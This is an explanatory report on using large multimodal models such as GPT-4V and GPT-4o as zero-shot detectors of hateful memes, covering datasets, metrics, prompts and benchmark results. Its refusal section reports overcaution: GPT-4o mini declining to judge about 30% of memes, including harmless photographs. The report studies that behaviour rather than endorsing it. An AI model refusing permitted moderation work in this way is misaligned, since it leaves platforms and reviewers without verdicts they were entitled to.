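# Zero-shot detection of hateful content with large multimodal models, and their reliability as content moderators

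## What counts as hateful content and how detection is scored

Zero-shot detection of hateful content means asking a general AI model, in ordinary language, whether a post, picture or meme is hateful, without training the model on examples that people have labelled. The models are large multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, which take in images and text together and answer in text. A meme here is an image with a short text on it, meant to be copied and shared. Platforms receive far more of this material than people can inspect, so they want software that can judge it. How far anyone can trust the software depends on what "hateful" means and how errors are counted.

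### Definitions

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition covers any communication, including memes and cartoons, that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their identity, such as their race, religion or gender. The definition excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders or articles of faith.

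Most research on memes uses a narrower definition from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Facebook's AI researchers. The paper defines hate speech as "a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics" such as race, religion, caste, nationality, immigration status, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or disease. Attacks include violent or dehumanizing speech, claims that a group is inferior, calls to exclude or segregate it, and mockery of hate crimes. Insulting a celebrity is not hateful under this definition unless the insult is based on a protected characteristic. Attacking a terrorist organization is not hateful either, but equating it with an ethnic group is. Anyone applying the definition therefore needs to know a fair amount about the world, including who is in the picture.

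Kiela and colleagues note that their definition resembles Facebook's rules of the time, but those rules have since changed. *Hateful Conduct*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, no longer lists comparisons of women to household objects as prohibited content, as the previous version did. "Dishwasher" is one of the most frequent words in the hateful memes that Kiela and colleagues collected, and they trace it to that comparison. Some of those memes might still break another clause, but labels from 2020 no longer reliably show what Meta would remove today.

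A single yes-or-no label also combines rudeness with hostility to a group. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 of the same memes for each separately. They found that 31% were both uncivil in tone and intolerant in content, 13% were uncivil but not intolerant, and 6% were intolerant but civil. A detector that reacts to tone will make mistakes on the last two groups.

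Memes add another difficulty because the text and image may each be harmless alone but hateful together, so a program that analyzes only one of them would miss the hateful meaning. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with the caption "love the way you smell today" on a photograph of a skunk. The caption is a compliment and the photograph is an ordinary animal picture, but together they make an insult. The insult is mean but not hateful, since "you" could be anybody. If the caption addressed the followers of a religion, the meme would liken them to a foul-smelling animal and would meet the definition of hate speech.

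### What a moderator decides

Deciding whether an item is hateful is separate from deciding what to do about it. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines content moderation as detecting, identifying and addressing illegal or rule-breaking content. The measures it lists include removing an item, disabling access to it, showing it to fewer people, cutting off the money it earns and closing the account behind it. A moderator can also leave the item up or pass it to someone else for review. Spence and DeMarco (2025) report in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* that human moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to make both decisions.

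Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one AI model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human team. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems may remove content automatically when they predict a violation with near certainty. Otherwise they queue it for human reviewers, ranked by how severe it is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The same wrong prediction can therefore take up half a minute of a reviewer's time or lead to the removal of a user's post, depending on which action the platform has attached to it.

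### From trained classifiers to written instructions

For years the prediction came from a purpose-built classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a company turns its policy into guidelines, people label items according to those guidelines, and engineers train a model on the labels. By 2020 engineers typically started with a model that had already learned from large amounts of general text and images, then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of the one task. This approach still works well on many tasks, but the policy is stored in the labels, so they have to be changed whenever the policy does.

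Policies change often. Meta lists 25 dated versions of its former hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024, or about one every three months. Each revision can leave older labels out of date, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabeling existing data is often impractical. Hateful content changes too, so a classifier trained on last year's slurs has not seen the new ones. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer AI systems can follow fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and regional slang.

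Labelling is also slow. Kiela and colleagues report that each finished meme in their dataset took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time, which included rebuilding the memes as well as judging them. For 10,000 memes that comes to 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The work can also harm the people who do it. Facebook has said that its AI learns from its reviewers' decisions, so reviewing and labelling are partly the same job. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 professional moderators at one company, of whom 76.9% had encountered hate speech at work. About a quarter showed moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing content daily scored worse than those who saw it less often. A one-time survey cannot prove that the content caused the distress, and the moderators had also seen other kinds of content, including child sexual abuse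 material. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) also describes moderators who report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the work.

The alternative is to put the policy into the model's instructions. In *zero-shot* use, the model gets a description of the task and the item to judge, but no labelled examples. In *few-shot* use, the instructions also include a few labelled examples. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, placed three labelled memes with short justifications before the one to be judged. Unlike fine-tuning, neither method alters the model. Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*, say they studied the zero-shot method on memes because good labelled data is scarce.

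OpenAI was an early promoter of moderating content with a policy written into a prompt. Its *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) reported that the language model cut the cycle of revising a policy from months to hours. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) accompanied the broad release of image input, which let anyone with access show the model a meme and ask whether it was hateful. This is convenient, but *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a policy in a prompt is too unstable on its own to deliver what its promoters hope for, partly because users can craft content that manipulates the model.

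Zero-shot detection removes labelled data from training but still needs it for evaluation. Palla and colleagues point out that checking whether a model applies a policy as its writers intended requires comparing its answers with human judgements. Kiela and colleagues built the standard collection of such judgements for memes.

### The Hateful Memes dataset

The researchers started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Filtering out duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that were not in English or that broke other rules, such as those on nudity or calls to violence. The team also removed memes with slurs, because a model could classify these from the text alone. About 46,000 candidates remained. For each, annotators searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that would preserve the meme's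 meaning. If they found one, they rebuilt the meme with the original text on the new picture, and if not, they dropped it. The researchers could then distribute the rebuilt memes legally.

A different set of annotators, who had completed four hours of training and three practice rounds, rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure. (The paper reports three annotators per meme in one sentence and five annotations in the next.) Experts settled serious disagreements, and the team discarded memes on which the experts also disagreed. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this "moderate".

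For each hateful meme, the annotators then tried to construct *benign confounders*, harmless near-copies in which only the picture or only the text differs. For the skunk meme, one confounder would keep the caption and show roses, and another would keep the skunk and read "skunks have a very particular smell". Confounders make the dataset hard because a model can't score well just by learning which words tend to appear in hateful memes. "Dishwasher", for example, appears often in the hateful memes but also in their harmless copies, so the word alone is weak evidence that a meme is hateful.

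The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, a tenth of which form the test set. Of the test memes, 40% are hateful only through the combination of image and text, 10% are hateful through the image or the text alone, 20% are confounders with a changed image, 20% are confounders with changed text, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Half of the test set is therefore hateful, which is very different from the proportion among posts on a real platform.

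Kiela and colleagues tested models of the day that had all been fine-tuned on the training portion. A model that saw only the text classified 62.8% of the test memes correctly. Models that saw only the image got about 52.5%, barely better than chance. The best multimodal model, a version of VisualBERT, reached 69.47%, while human annotators reached 84.7%. Older accounts give a lower figure for the best model. *Hateful Memes*, by DrivenData, the company that hosted a public competition on the dataset, gives under 65%, which comes from the paper's first version. The competition drew more than 3,300 participants, and DrivenData reports that the winners classified 70–75% of the memes correctly.

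The human score of 84.7% measures how often a second group of annotators agreed with the labels set by the first group and its experts. It comes from ten batches, each labelled by separate annotators who were trained but not experts, with scores between 83% and 87%. *Vilio* (Muennighoff, 2020) reports the organizers' remark that real human performance might be closer to 100%. A model that scores above 84.7% has matched the dataset's labels better than those annotators did, but it does not necessarily understand hate better. Agreement also depends heavily on who does the labelling. When Herrmann and colleagues relabelled their share of the memes, their two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, while a trained non-expert agreed with either expert at only about 0.4. The experts reviewed the memes they disagreed on a second time, which may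 explain part of the gap.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose that people have labelled 100 posts and found 20 of them hateful. A model judges the same posts, with these results (the numbers are invented for the illustration):

| Human label | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A table of this kind is a *confusion matrix*, and nearly every score in the literature comes out of its four inner cells.

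*Accuracy* is the share of all posts that the model gets right (15 + 70 out of 100, or 85%). *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are hateful by the human labels (15 of 25, or 60%). *Recall* is the share of hateful posts that the model flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that it flags (10 of 80, or 12.5%). People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Both depend on the ten wrongly flagged posts, but precision is a share of the 25 flagged posts and the false positive rate is a share of the 80 harmless ones, so 40% of the flags are wrong even though the model flags only 12.5% of harmless posts.

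*F1* combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

That is the F1 for the hateful class. The same calculation for the harmless class gives a precision of 70 out of 75, a recall of 70 out of 80, and an F1 of 0.90. *Macro-F1* is the simple average of the two F1 scores, about 0.78, so the small hateful class counts as much as the large harmless one.

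Accuracy gives the hateful class only the weight of its numbers, and this is why it misleads. Compare the model above with a timid one that flags just five posts, all of them hateful, and with a "detector" that flags nothing at all:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 (hateful) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model above | 85% | 60% | 75% | 12.5% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
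| Timid model | 85% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Flags nothing | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.44 |

The first two have the same accuracy, but one flags ten harmless posts and the other misses fifteen hateful ones, a difference that would matter a great deal to a platform. The third flags nothing and still scores 80%. If only one post in a hundred were hateful, it would score 99%.

On a test set that is half hateful, like that of Hateful Memes, a model that flags nothing gets only 50% accuracy, so accuracy is a fairer measure there. Precision becomes less trustworthy, because there are fewer harmless posts to flag by mistake. With the same recall and false positive rate as above, the first model would have a precision of 86% on a half-hateful set, against 60% in the example.

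Even on a balanced set, accuracy does not show whether a model tends to miss harmful memes or flag harmless ones, so Herrmann and colleagues subtract the false positive rate from the share of harmful memes that the model misses. The difference was 0.74 for LLaVA-1.6, an open multimodal model they fine-tuned on the original hateful-or-not labels, so the model missed at least 74% of the harmful memes.

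The remaining common measure, *AUROC*, is for models that give each post a score instead of a yes-or-no label. To turn scores into labels, one picks a threshold and flags every post above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking.

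In the crudest case, each of the 100 posts scores 1 if flagged and 0 if passed. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 ways to pair a hateful post with a harmless one. The hateful post scores higher in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs, and the two tie in 500. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 1,050 + 250 = 1,300 out of 1,600, an AUROC of 81%. A model with finer scores could do better by ranking the hateful post higher in the pairs that are tied here.

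AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it and still give poor verdicts. Muennighoff's entry, which combined 19 fine-tuned models and took second place in the Hateful Memes competition, had an AUROC of 82.5% on the dataset's test memes, close to the 82.65% that Muennighoff lists for humans. But its yes-or-no verdicts were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for people. Muennighoff attributes this gap to the system being tuned to rank memes, while people are better at saying yes or no.

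## How a prompt turns a multimodal model into a hate detector

A multimodal model produces only text, but accuracy, F1 and the other scores require a label or a number for every post. Using the model as a detector therefore takes a prompt that asks for a judgement and a rule that turns the answer into a label. Both choices can change the results by many percentage points.

### From a meme to a label

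A hypothetical meme shows a photograph of a scowling cat with the caption "Never trust anyone who likes Mondays". It is harmless but disparages a group of people, so a detector has to determine that liking Mondays is not a protected characteristic.

Researchers send the model the image, and many also send the caption as separate text, extracted from the image by optical character recognition (OCR). Newer models can usually read the caption themselves, so the extra text does not always help. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, Van and Wu (2025) tested models with and without the extracted text on the 1,000 test memes of the Hateful Memes dataset. The text raised the accuracy of Gemini Pro Vision, an early Google model, from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 75.5% to 75.0%. On another 2,000 memes from the same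 dataset, adding the text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by four points, and Van and Wu do not establish why.

The prompt goes in with the image. Most prompts contain a role, a definition, a question and an answer format. This one is invented too, but its parts are typical:

> You review memes for a social media platform. A meme is hateful if it attacks people, openly or by implication, because of their race, religion, nationality, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or illness. Attacks include calling such people inferior or less than human and demanding their exclusion. Mocking people for anything else does not count. Judge the picture and the words together, because each may be harmless alone. The words on this image are "Never trust anyone who likes Mondays". Is this meme hateful? Explain your reasoning in two sentences. Then write HATEFUL or NOT HATEFUL on a new line,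 followed by the probability that the meme is hateful, from 0 to 100.

The prompt contains no labelled memes, so this is zero-shot use. A platform could replace the short definition with its full policy. *PEST* (2026) uses a similar prompt but adds a written description of the picture.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might write that the caption teases people who enjoy Mondays, that they are not a protected group, and that the cat only adds to the joke. On the last line it writes "NOT HATEFUL 2". A short program reads that line, records the label "harmless" and a score of 2, and ignores the rest. If the human label is also "harmless", the meme is counted in the bottom right cell of the confusion matrix.

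When the prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, the explanation can influence the verdict, because each token the model generates depends on the ones before it. An explanation given afterwards can only justify a verdict already made. Van and Wu ask for the explanation first, and PEST asks for the verdict first. OpenAI reported that early versions of GPT-4V often produced stereotypes when testers made the model choose between options and then asked it to explain the choice.

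Reading the last line works only if the model follows the format. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SyRHM*, ask for structured data with a single true-or-false field. *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* (2026) describes a stricter system, which forbids explanations and compares each answer with a list of valid ones. If the answer matches none of them, the system repeats the question up to ten times, then records a fallback value if there is still no match. Van and Wu, in *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes* (2023), guarded against chance variation by asking five times and taking the majority answer.

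### Labels, stated scores and token probabilities

A yes-or-no answer is the easiest kind to use, but it gives a platform no threshold to adjust. If the model flags too many harmless memes, the platform has to rewrite the prompt without knowing whether that will help.

If the model states a score, like the 2 for the cat meme, the platform can set a threshold and adjust it. However, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that 70% of the memes with a score of 70 are hateful. Van and Wu show three of GPT-4o's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A meme mocking a transgender woman got 0.7 and a picture of watermelon slices captioned "overdose" got 0.01, and both verdicts matched the human labels. The third meme was hateful because of wordplay that GPT-4o missed, and it got 0.0, so any threshold low enough to catch it would flag every other meme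 too.

Van and Wu's results also allow a rough check of whether the models' stated probabilities add anything to their yes-or-no labels. On a test set that is about half hateful, the labels alone give an AUROC roughly equal to their accuracy, so useful probabilities should push AUROC above that. Gemini Pro Vision's AUROC was 70.0%, higher than its accuracy of 66.1%. GPT-4o's AUROC was 74.2%, slightly below its accuracy of 75.5%, so its probabilities ranked the memes no better than its labels alone would have.

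The choice of threshold can greatly affect accuracy. In *Towards Training-Free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models*, Sun, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate video scenes from 0 to 1. They told it that 0.5 meant aggressive or offensive and 1 meant explicitly hateful. Accuracy was 71.5% with a threshold of 0.5, but only 51.5% at 0.4 and 54.8% at 0.7. Sun and colleagues take the peak at 0.5 as a sign that the model uses the scale coherently. But the 20-point drop between 0.5 and 0.4 means that at least a fifth of the items scored in that range, probably many of them at exactly 0.5. Anyone who changes the model or the wording of the scale would need labelled examples to find the right threshold again.

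Some researchers, including Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, prompt the model for its confidence in its verdict instead of the probability that the meme is hateful. These confidence scores must be converted before they can be used to rank memes, because 95% confidence in "not hateful" means a 5% chance of hatefulness.

A score can also be computed from token probabilities, without asking the model for a number. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.96, with the remainder spread over other words, the score is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.96), or about 2%. This score is much finer-grained than stated scores, which tend to be round numbers. The method needs access to the probabilities, which anyone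 running an open model has but some commercial services do not provide. It also works poorly when the model writes a long explanation before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Like stated scores, token probabilities need checking against human labels before anyone treats them as real frequencies.

### How much the wording matters

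Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test of prompt wording in *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper. They used eight prompts. Each told the model to classify the meme and included a definition, the extracted caption, both or neither. Each also asked for either the label alone or the label with an explanation of up to 30 words. They ran the prompts on five open models and four datasets: 500 memes from Hateful Memes, 1,000 from a collection on misogyny, 355 on US politics and 354 on COVID-19.

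The table gives the macro-F1 of three of the models, averaged over the four datasets, with larger datasets counting for more. IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 are open multimodal models from 2023, and 7B, 9B and 13B are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Added to the plain prompt | Answer requested | IDEFICS 9B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Label | 43.5 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
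| Definition | Label | too few valid answers | 45.8 | 57.9 |
| Caption text | Label | 52.3 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| Both | Label | 40.4 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Both | Label and explanation | 39.7 | 60.5 | 49.6 |

With the plain prompt, the smaller LLaVA had an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of 33% on the Hateful Memes sample. Half of the sample was hateful, so these scores mean that the model gave every meme the same label. When the prompt included a definition, the caption and a request for an explanation, the same model came close to the best result in the study. The larger LLaVA got that best result, 62.0, but lost 12 points when the prompt also asked for an explanation. IDEFICS did best with the caption and no definition.

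No wording was best for all the models, so a low score from a single prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model. The high scores also need some caution, because Rizwan and colleagues found the best combination by comparing all of them on labelled memes. Someone without labelled memes would not have known which combination to pick, and the winning combination usually does a little worse on new material.

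These models were small, and the researchers had compressed them to fit their hardware. Evidence on later models is patchier, but the prompt's wording still affected performance. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a score directly, it reached an AUROC of 56.5%. Adding a moderator's role and a definition of hateful content to the prompt raised this to 65.8%.

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in the language of the meme. On Arabic memes, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.66 with the English prompt to 0.32 with the Arabic one, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76 with both. Adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's scores to 0.73 in English and 0.72 in Arabic, so its difficulty may have been with the translated instructions and not the memes. Some newer models are clearly steadier than others, but a developer can't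 know whether a particular model is steady without testing it.

Van and Wu credit their detailed definition with a large improvement, but their evidence is weak. They gave the detailed prompt to GPT-4o and Gemini but a simple one to Flamingo and OpenFlamingo, two older models, so the difference in results could come from the models as easily as from the prompts. They do show one meme about a "dishwasher" that GPT-4o called lighthearted when the prompt only asked whether it was hateful.

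### Splitting the judgement into steps

Another approach is to divide the task among several prompts, as Sun and colleagues do in LELA, a system that finds the hateful moments in a video. Separate programs first turn the video into text: a transcript of the speech, the words on the screen, and descriptions of the music, of each frame, and of the action across frames. LELA then pairs the transcript with each of the other four texts. For each pair, a language model summarizes the content, explains whether it conveys hate, and gives a score from 0 to 1. The frame's score is the highest of the four. This takes about 12 language model calls per frame, in addition to running the programs that write the descriptions.

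Sun and colleagues added the parts one at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the language model:

| Set-up | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Speech only, direct request for a score | 56.5% |
| With a role and a definition | 65.8% |
| With written reasoning before the score | 68.3% |
| With frame descriptions | 68.9% |
| With on-screen text | 71.5% |
| With music | 71.8% |
| With action across frames | 72.3% |

The role and definition account for more than half of the total gain and require only a longer prompt. The four extra descriptions add 4.0 points, from 68.3% to 72.3%, with 2.6 of those points coming from on-screen text alone. Music and action together add 0.8 points but take up half of the 12 calls.

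On HateMM, a collection of hateful and harmless online videos, LELA missed 45% of the hateful content, even though taking the highest of four scores should make it quick to flag. Of the content it flagged, 82% was hateful. Sun and colleagues call the results comparable to those of trained systems, but LELA's accuracy on HateMM was 71.5%, while the best trained system in their comparison reached 87.8%.

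*PrismAgent* (Ding, Yang and Zhang, 2026) gives the same model four roles modelled on a criminal case. For the cat meme, the *analyst* would write a kind version of the caption ("Monday people, please share your secret") and a nasty one ("Monday people have no friends"). For the original and both rewrites, the *investigator* finds three similar memes in an unlabelled collection and writes general rules for judging such memes. The *prosecutor* then judges the original meme three times, once with each set of rules. If the three verdicts agree, that verdict stands. If not, the *judge* compares the arguments, looks at what seven similar memes have in common, and decides. A meme takes 14 calls if the verdicts agree and 16 if they don't.

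SyRHM, the system by Wang and colleagues, calls the model four times. In the first call, the model lists what is in the meme and describes it, and the program uses this description to find three similar memes in an unlabelled collection. In the second, the model translates the definition of hate and all the descriptions into logical statements. For the cat meme, one statement might be "the target likes Mondays". In the third call, the model writes a list of checks, such as whether the target has a protected characteristic, and in the fourth it carries out the checks with the image in view.

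Both systems are more accurate than a single prompt to the same model, but they take considerably longer. The accuracy figures below are for Hateful Memes, and the times are for HarM, the collection of COVID-19 memes. The two systems used different models and different samples of Hateful Memes, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

| System and model | Single prompt | Several steps | Calls per meme | Time per meme |
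|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrismAgent, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 55.2% | 64.0% | 14–16 | 33 seconds |
| PrismAgent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4% | 68.2% | 14–16 | not reported |
| SyRHM, Qwen2.5-VL 7B with a 14B text model | 63.2% | 66.1% | 4 | 62 seconds |

A single prompt took LLaVA about 5 seconds, and PrismAgent takes six times as long. SyRHM makes fewer calls but is slower, mainly because writing out the logical statements takes 35 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest using it as a second reviewer for difficult cases that a fast filter forwards, and do not intend it for real-time moderation.

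It is less clear that PrismAgent's gain comes from the roles themselves. Ding and colleagues also asked LLaVA the same question many times and combined the answers, using a similar amount of computation. This reached 62.2% on Hateful Memes, a gain of 7.0 points, compared with PrismAgent's 8.8. The difference is nine memes out of 500. On the misogyny memes, repeated asking gained 10.0 points and PrismAgent gained 10.6. The roles added much only on HarM, where PrismAgent scored 70.6% and repeated asking scored 66.4%.

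PrismAgent is also sensitive to how many similar memes its investigator looks up. With two instead of three, accuracy on Hateful Memes dropped to 55.2%, the same as with a single prompt. With four, it was 60.2%. Because changing this one setting can erase its advantage, PrismAgent may not do as well on memes for which nobody has tuned it.

The gains also depend on the model. PrismAgent did not improve the smallest LLaVA's accuracy on Hateful Memes, and it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the misogyny memes only from 80.0% to 80.5%. Using a better model can improve accuracy more than using a better procedure. In the same study, GPT-4o with a single prompt scored 68.8% on Hateful Memes and 81.0% on the misogyny memes. PrismAgent with its largest open model, LLaVA-1.6 34B, scored 66.8% and 73.2%, though it beat GPT-4o on HarM.

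### When the model refuses to answer

Sometimes the model gives no judgement. Developers try to stop people from producing harmful material by training models to refuse certain requests, and many also add separate filters for inputs and outputs. A moderator has to submit the same kind of material, and the safeguards do not always distinguish judging it from making it.

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V describes both kinds of safeguard. The company trained the model to refuse to identify people in pictures, infer traits such as race, or draw conclusions about people that the picture does not support. In internal tests, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI also ran separate software that read any text in an image and scored it against the company's moderation rules. Both measures can interfere with judging memes, since a meme may be hateful only because of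 who is in it.

The system card reports that GPT-4V handled hateful content unevenly, refusing some questions about hate symbols and extremist content but answering others. Outside experts found that it usually refused when they named a well-known hate group, but did not always refuse when the names or symbols were obscure. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when given pictures of them without names. Shown the Templar Cross, the emblem of a medieval crusading order, GPT-4V explained its historical meaning but missed that hate groups in the United States have adopted it. A moderator relying on this model could therefore get no verdict on well-known hateful material, and its verdicts on obscure material could be uninformed.

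Refusals remained common in at least one widely used model two years later. Selvanayagam and Kurti gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set and got usable responses for 487. Of these, 144 (30%) were refusals, usually a stock apology. A refusal is poor evidence that a meme is hateful, because the refused memes included not only a picture of Adolf Hitler but also a neutral photograph of a Pride parade, another of Ethiopian Jews, and a popular meme picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

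To find the cause, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the 144 images again without the separate caption text and with a neutral request to analyze the picture. The model refused 72 and answered the other 72. They conclude that the model has two independent filters, one for images and one for text, which block memes before it can consider the combination, but the test does not establish this. When the model accepted an image alone, the text, the combination, or the request to look for hate could have triggered the earlier refusal. The image files in this dataset also have the caption printed on them, so the second request probably still contained the words.

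How researchers count refusals can substantially change a result. Selvanayagam and Kurti labelled every refusal "hateful" with a confidence of 0.9. Their confusion matrix shows 217 flagged memes, of which 113 are hateful, and 12 hateful memes that were missed. That gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 52%, which they take as a sign that the model flags aggressively. The caption says the matrix leaves out refusals, but its cells add up to all 487 memes, so it must include them. In that case, 144 of the 217 flags were refusals, and the model itself called only 73 memes hateful. If the researchers had counted refusals as "harmless", recall would have been at most 58%.

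Other studies handle unclear answers differently. Rizwan and colleagues got few outright refusals but many vague answers. IDEFICS once gave a meme both labels, with a justification for each, and one version of InstructBLIP wrote that a meme was not harmful but "not harmless" either. The researchers left a prompt out of their ranking if it produced a valid label for fewer than 90% of the memes. One of the five models met this threshold with only one of the eight prompts. The system in *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* gives unresolved answers a separate value, which distinguishes them from real verdicts. It also tells the model to pick the closest valid answer when unsure, which reduces the number of unresolved answers but makes some labels forced guesses.

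The safest rule for a platform is to treat a refusal as a missing judgement and send the item to a person. The software then has to recognize refusals, whether they are apologies, empty answers or error messages. It also has to handle changes in the refusal rate, because developers adjust their safeguards from one model to the next. At the rate Selvanayagam and Kurti measured, people would still have to review three memes in every ten.

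## Accuracy on memes and text, from GPT-4V to current models

### GPT-4V's first scores

OpenAI released image input for GPT-4V in the autumn of 2023, and within weeks researchers were testing it on hateful memes. *GPT-4V(ision) as A Social Media Analysis Engine* (2023), a study of five social media tasks, tested the model on the 1,000 test memes of the Hateful Memes dataset, submitted four at a time through the ChatGPT web page. The researchers addressed the model as a "hate speech detection expert system" and asked it to answer 1 for each hateful picture and 0 for each harmless one, without defining hate. Showing four memes at once may have affected the answers, since the model could compare them or confuse their order, but the researchers did not test the memes one at a time for comparison.

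GPT-4V labelled 70.3% of the memes correctly, with an AUROC of 70.5%. This was a clear advance on earlier general-purpose models, which had reached AUROCs between 57.0% (Flamingo) and 63.9% (Microsoft's KOSMOS-1), also without training on the task. Of the memes that GPT-4V flagged, 87.1% were hateful. A model can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, so this figure alone is not enough to support the study's claim that GPT-4V is proficient at identifying hateful content. The study does not report recall, but the published figures are enough to estimate it.

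The test set has 490 hateful memes and 510 harmless ones. Let T be the number of hateful memes that GPT-4V flagged and F the number of harmless ones it flagged. Its correct answers are the T hateful memes it flagged plus the 510 − F harmless memes it passed. An accuracy of 70.3% means 703 correct answers:

T + (510 − F) = 703, so T − F = 193

The precision gives a second equation:

T / (T + F) = 0.871, so F = 0.148 × T

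Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.852 × T = 193, so T is about 227 and F about 34. Recall is then 227 / 490, or 46%, so GPT-4V missed more than half of the hateful memes. Its false positive rate is 34 / 510, or 6.7%.

This derived estimate is only approximate. For a detector that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of harmless memes passed. That average is 69.8% here, but the reported AUROC is 70.5%. All three published figures would fit if 50.5% of the scored memes were hateful, which could happen if a few answers were missing. Recall would then be about 48%. The estimate holds only if the published precision is correct.

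The same study tested GPT-4V on 550 posts from the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, taken from a collection about antisemitism and Islamophobia. Its accuracy was 60.6%. The study does not report what share of the posts were hateful, so readers cannot tell how much better this is than giving every post the same label.

### GOAT-Bench

In a larger test, *GOAT-Bench*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined 6,626 memes from existing datasets into five yes-or-no tasks and ran 11 models on them. Each prompt supplied the caption as text and asked "is this meme hateful?", with the adjective changed to suit the task. They set the models' randomness to zero and ran each test three times. In a second round, they added "let's think step by step" to the prompt, a common way to get a model to reason before it answers.

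The tasks have different shares of harmless memes, so the table includes the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing.

| Task | Memes | Flags nothing | GPT-4V | GPT-4V, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 2,000 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| Misogyny | 1,000 | 50.0% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Offensiveness | 743 | 59.0% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Sarcasm | 1,820 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Harmfulness | 1,063 | 58.2% | 65.9% | 66.9% |

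GPT-4V had the best overall score, but its margin over a baseline that flags nothing ranges from 31 points on misogyny to 9 on hatefulness and less than 3 on offensiveness. The misogyny task has a single, fairly specific target. The hatefulness memes come from the second test set of Hateful Memes, released for the final phase of the 2020 competition. Lin and colleagues chose them because neither the image nor the text alone is enough to classify them. The offensiveness memes are about the 2016 US presidential election, and "offensive" is a vague term that covers insults to anybody.

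The other models did worse on hatefulness. The best of them, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, reached 65.2% accuracy, less than three points above what a detector would get by flagging nothing. MMGPT did worst, with an accuracy of 37.5%, exactly the share of hateful memes in the task. Its macro-F1 of 27.3% also matches that of a detector that flags everything, so it must have called nearly every meme hateful.

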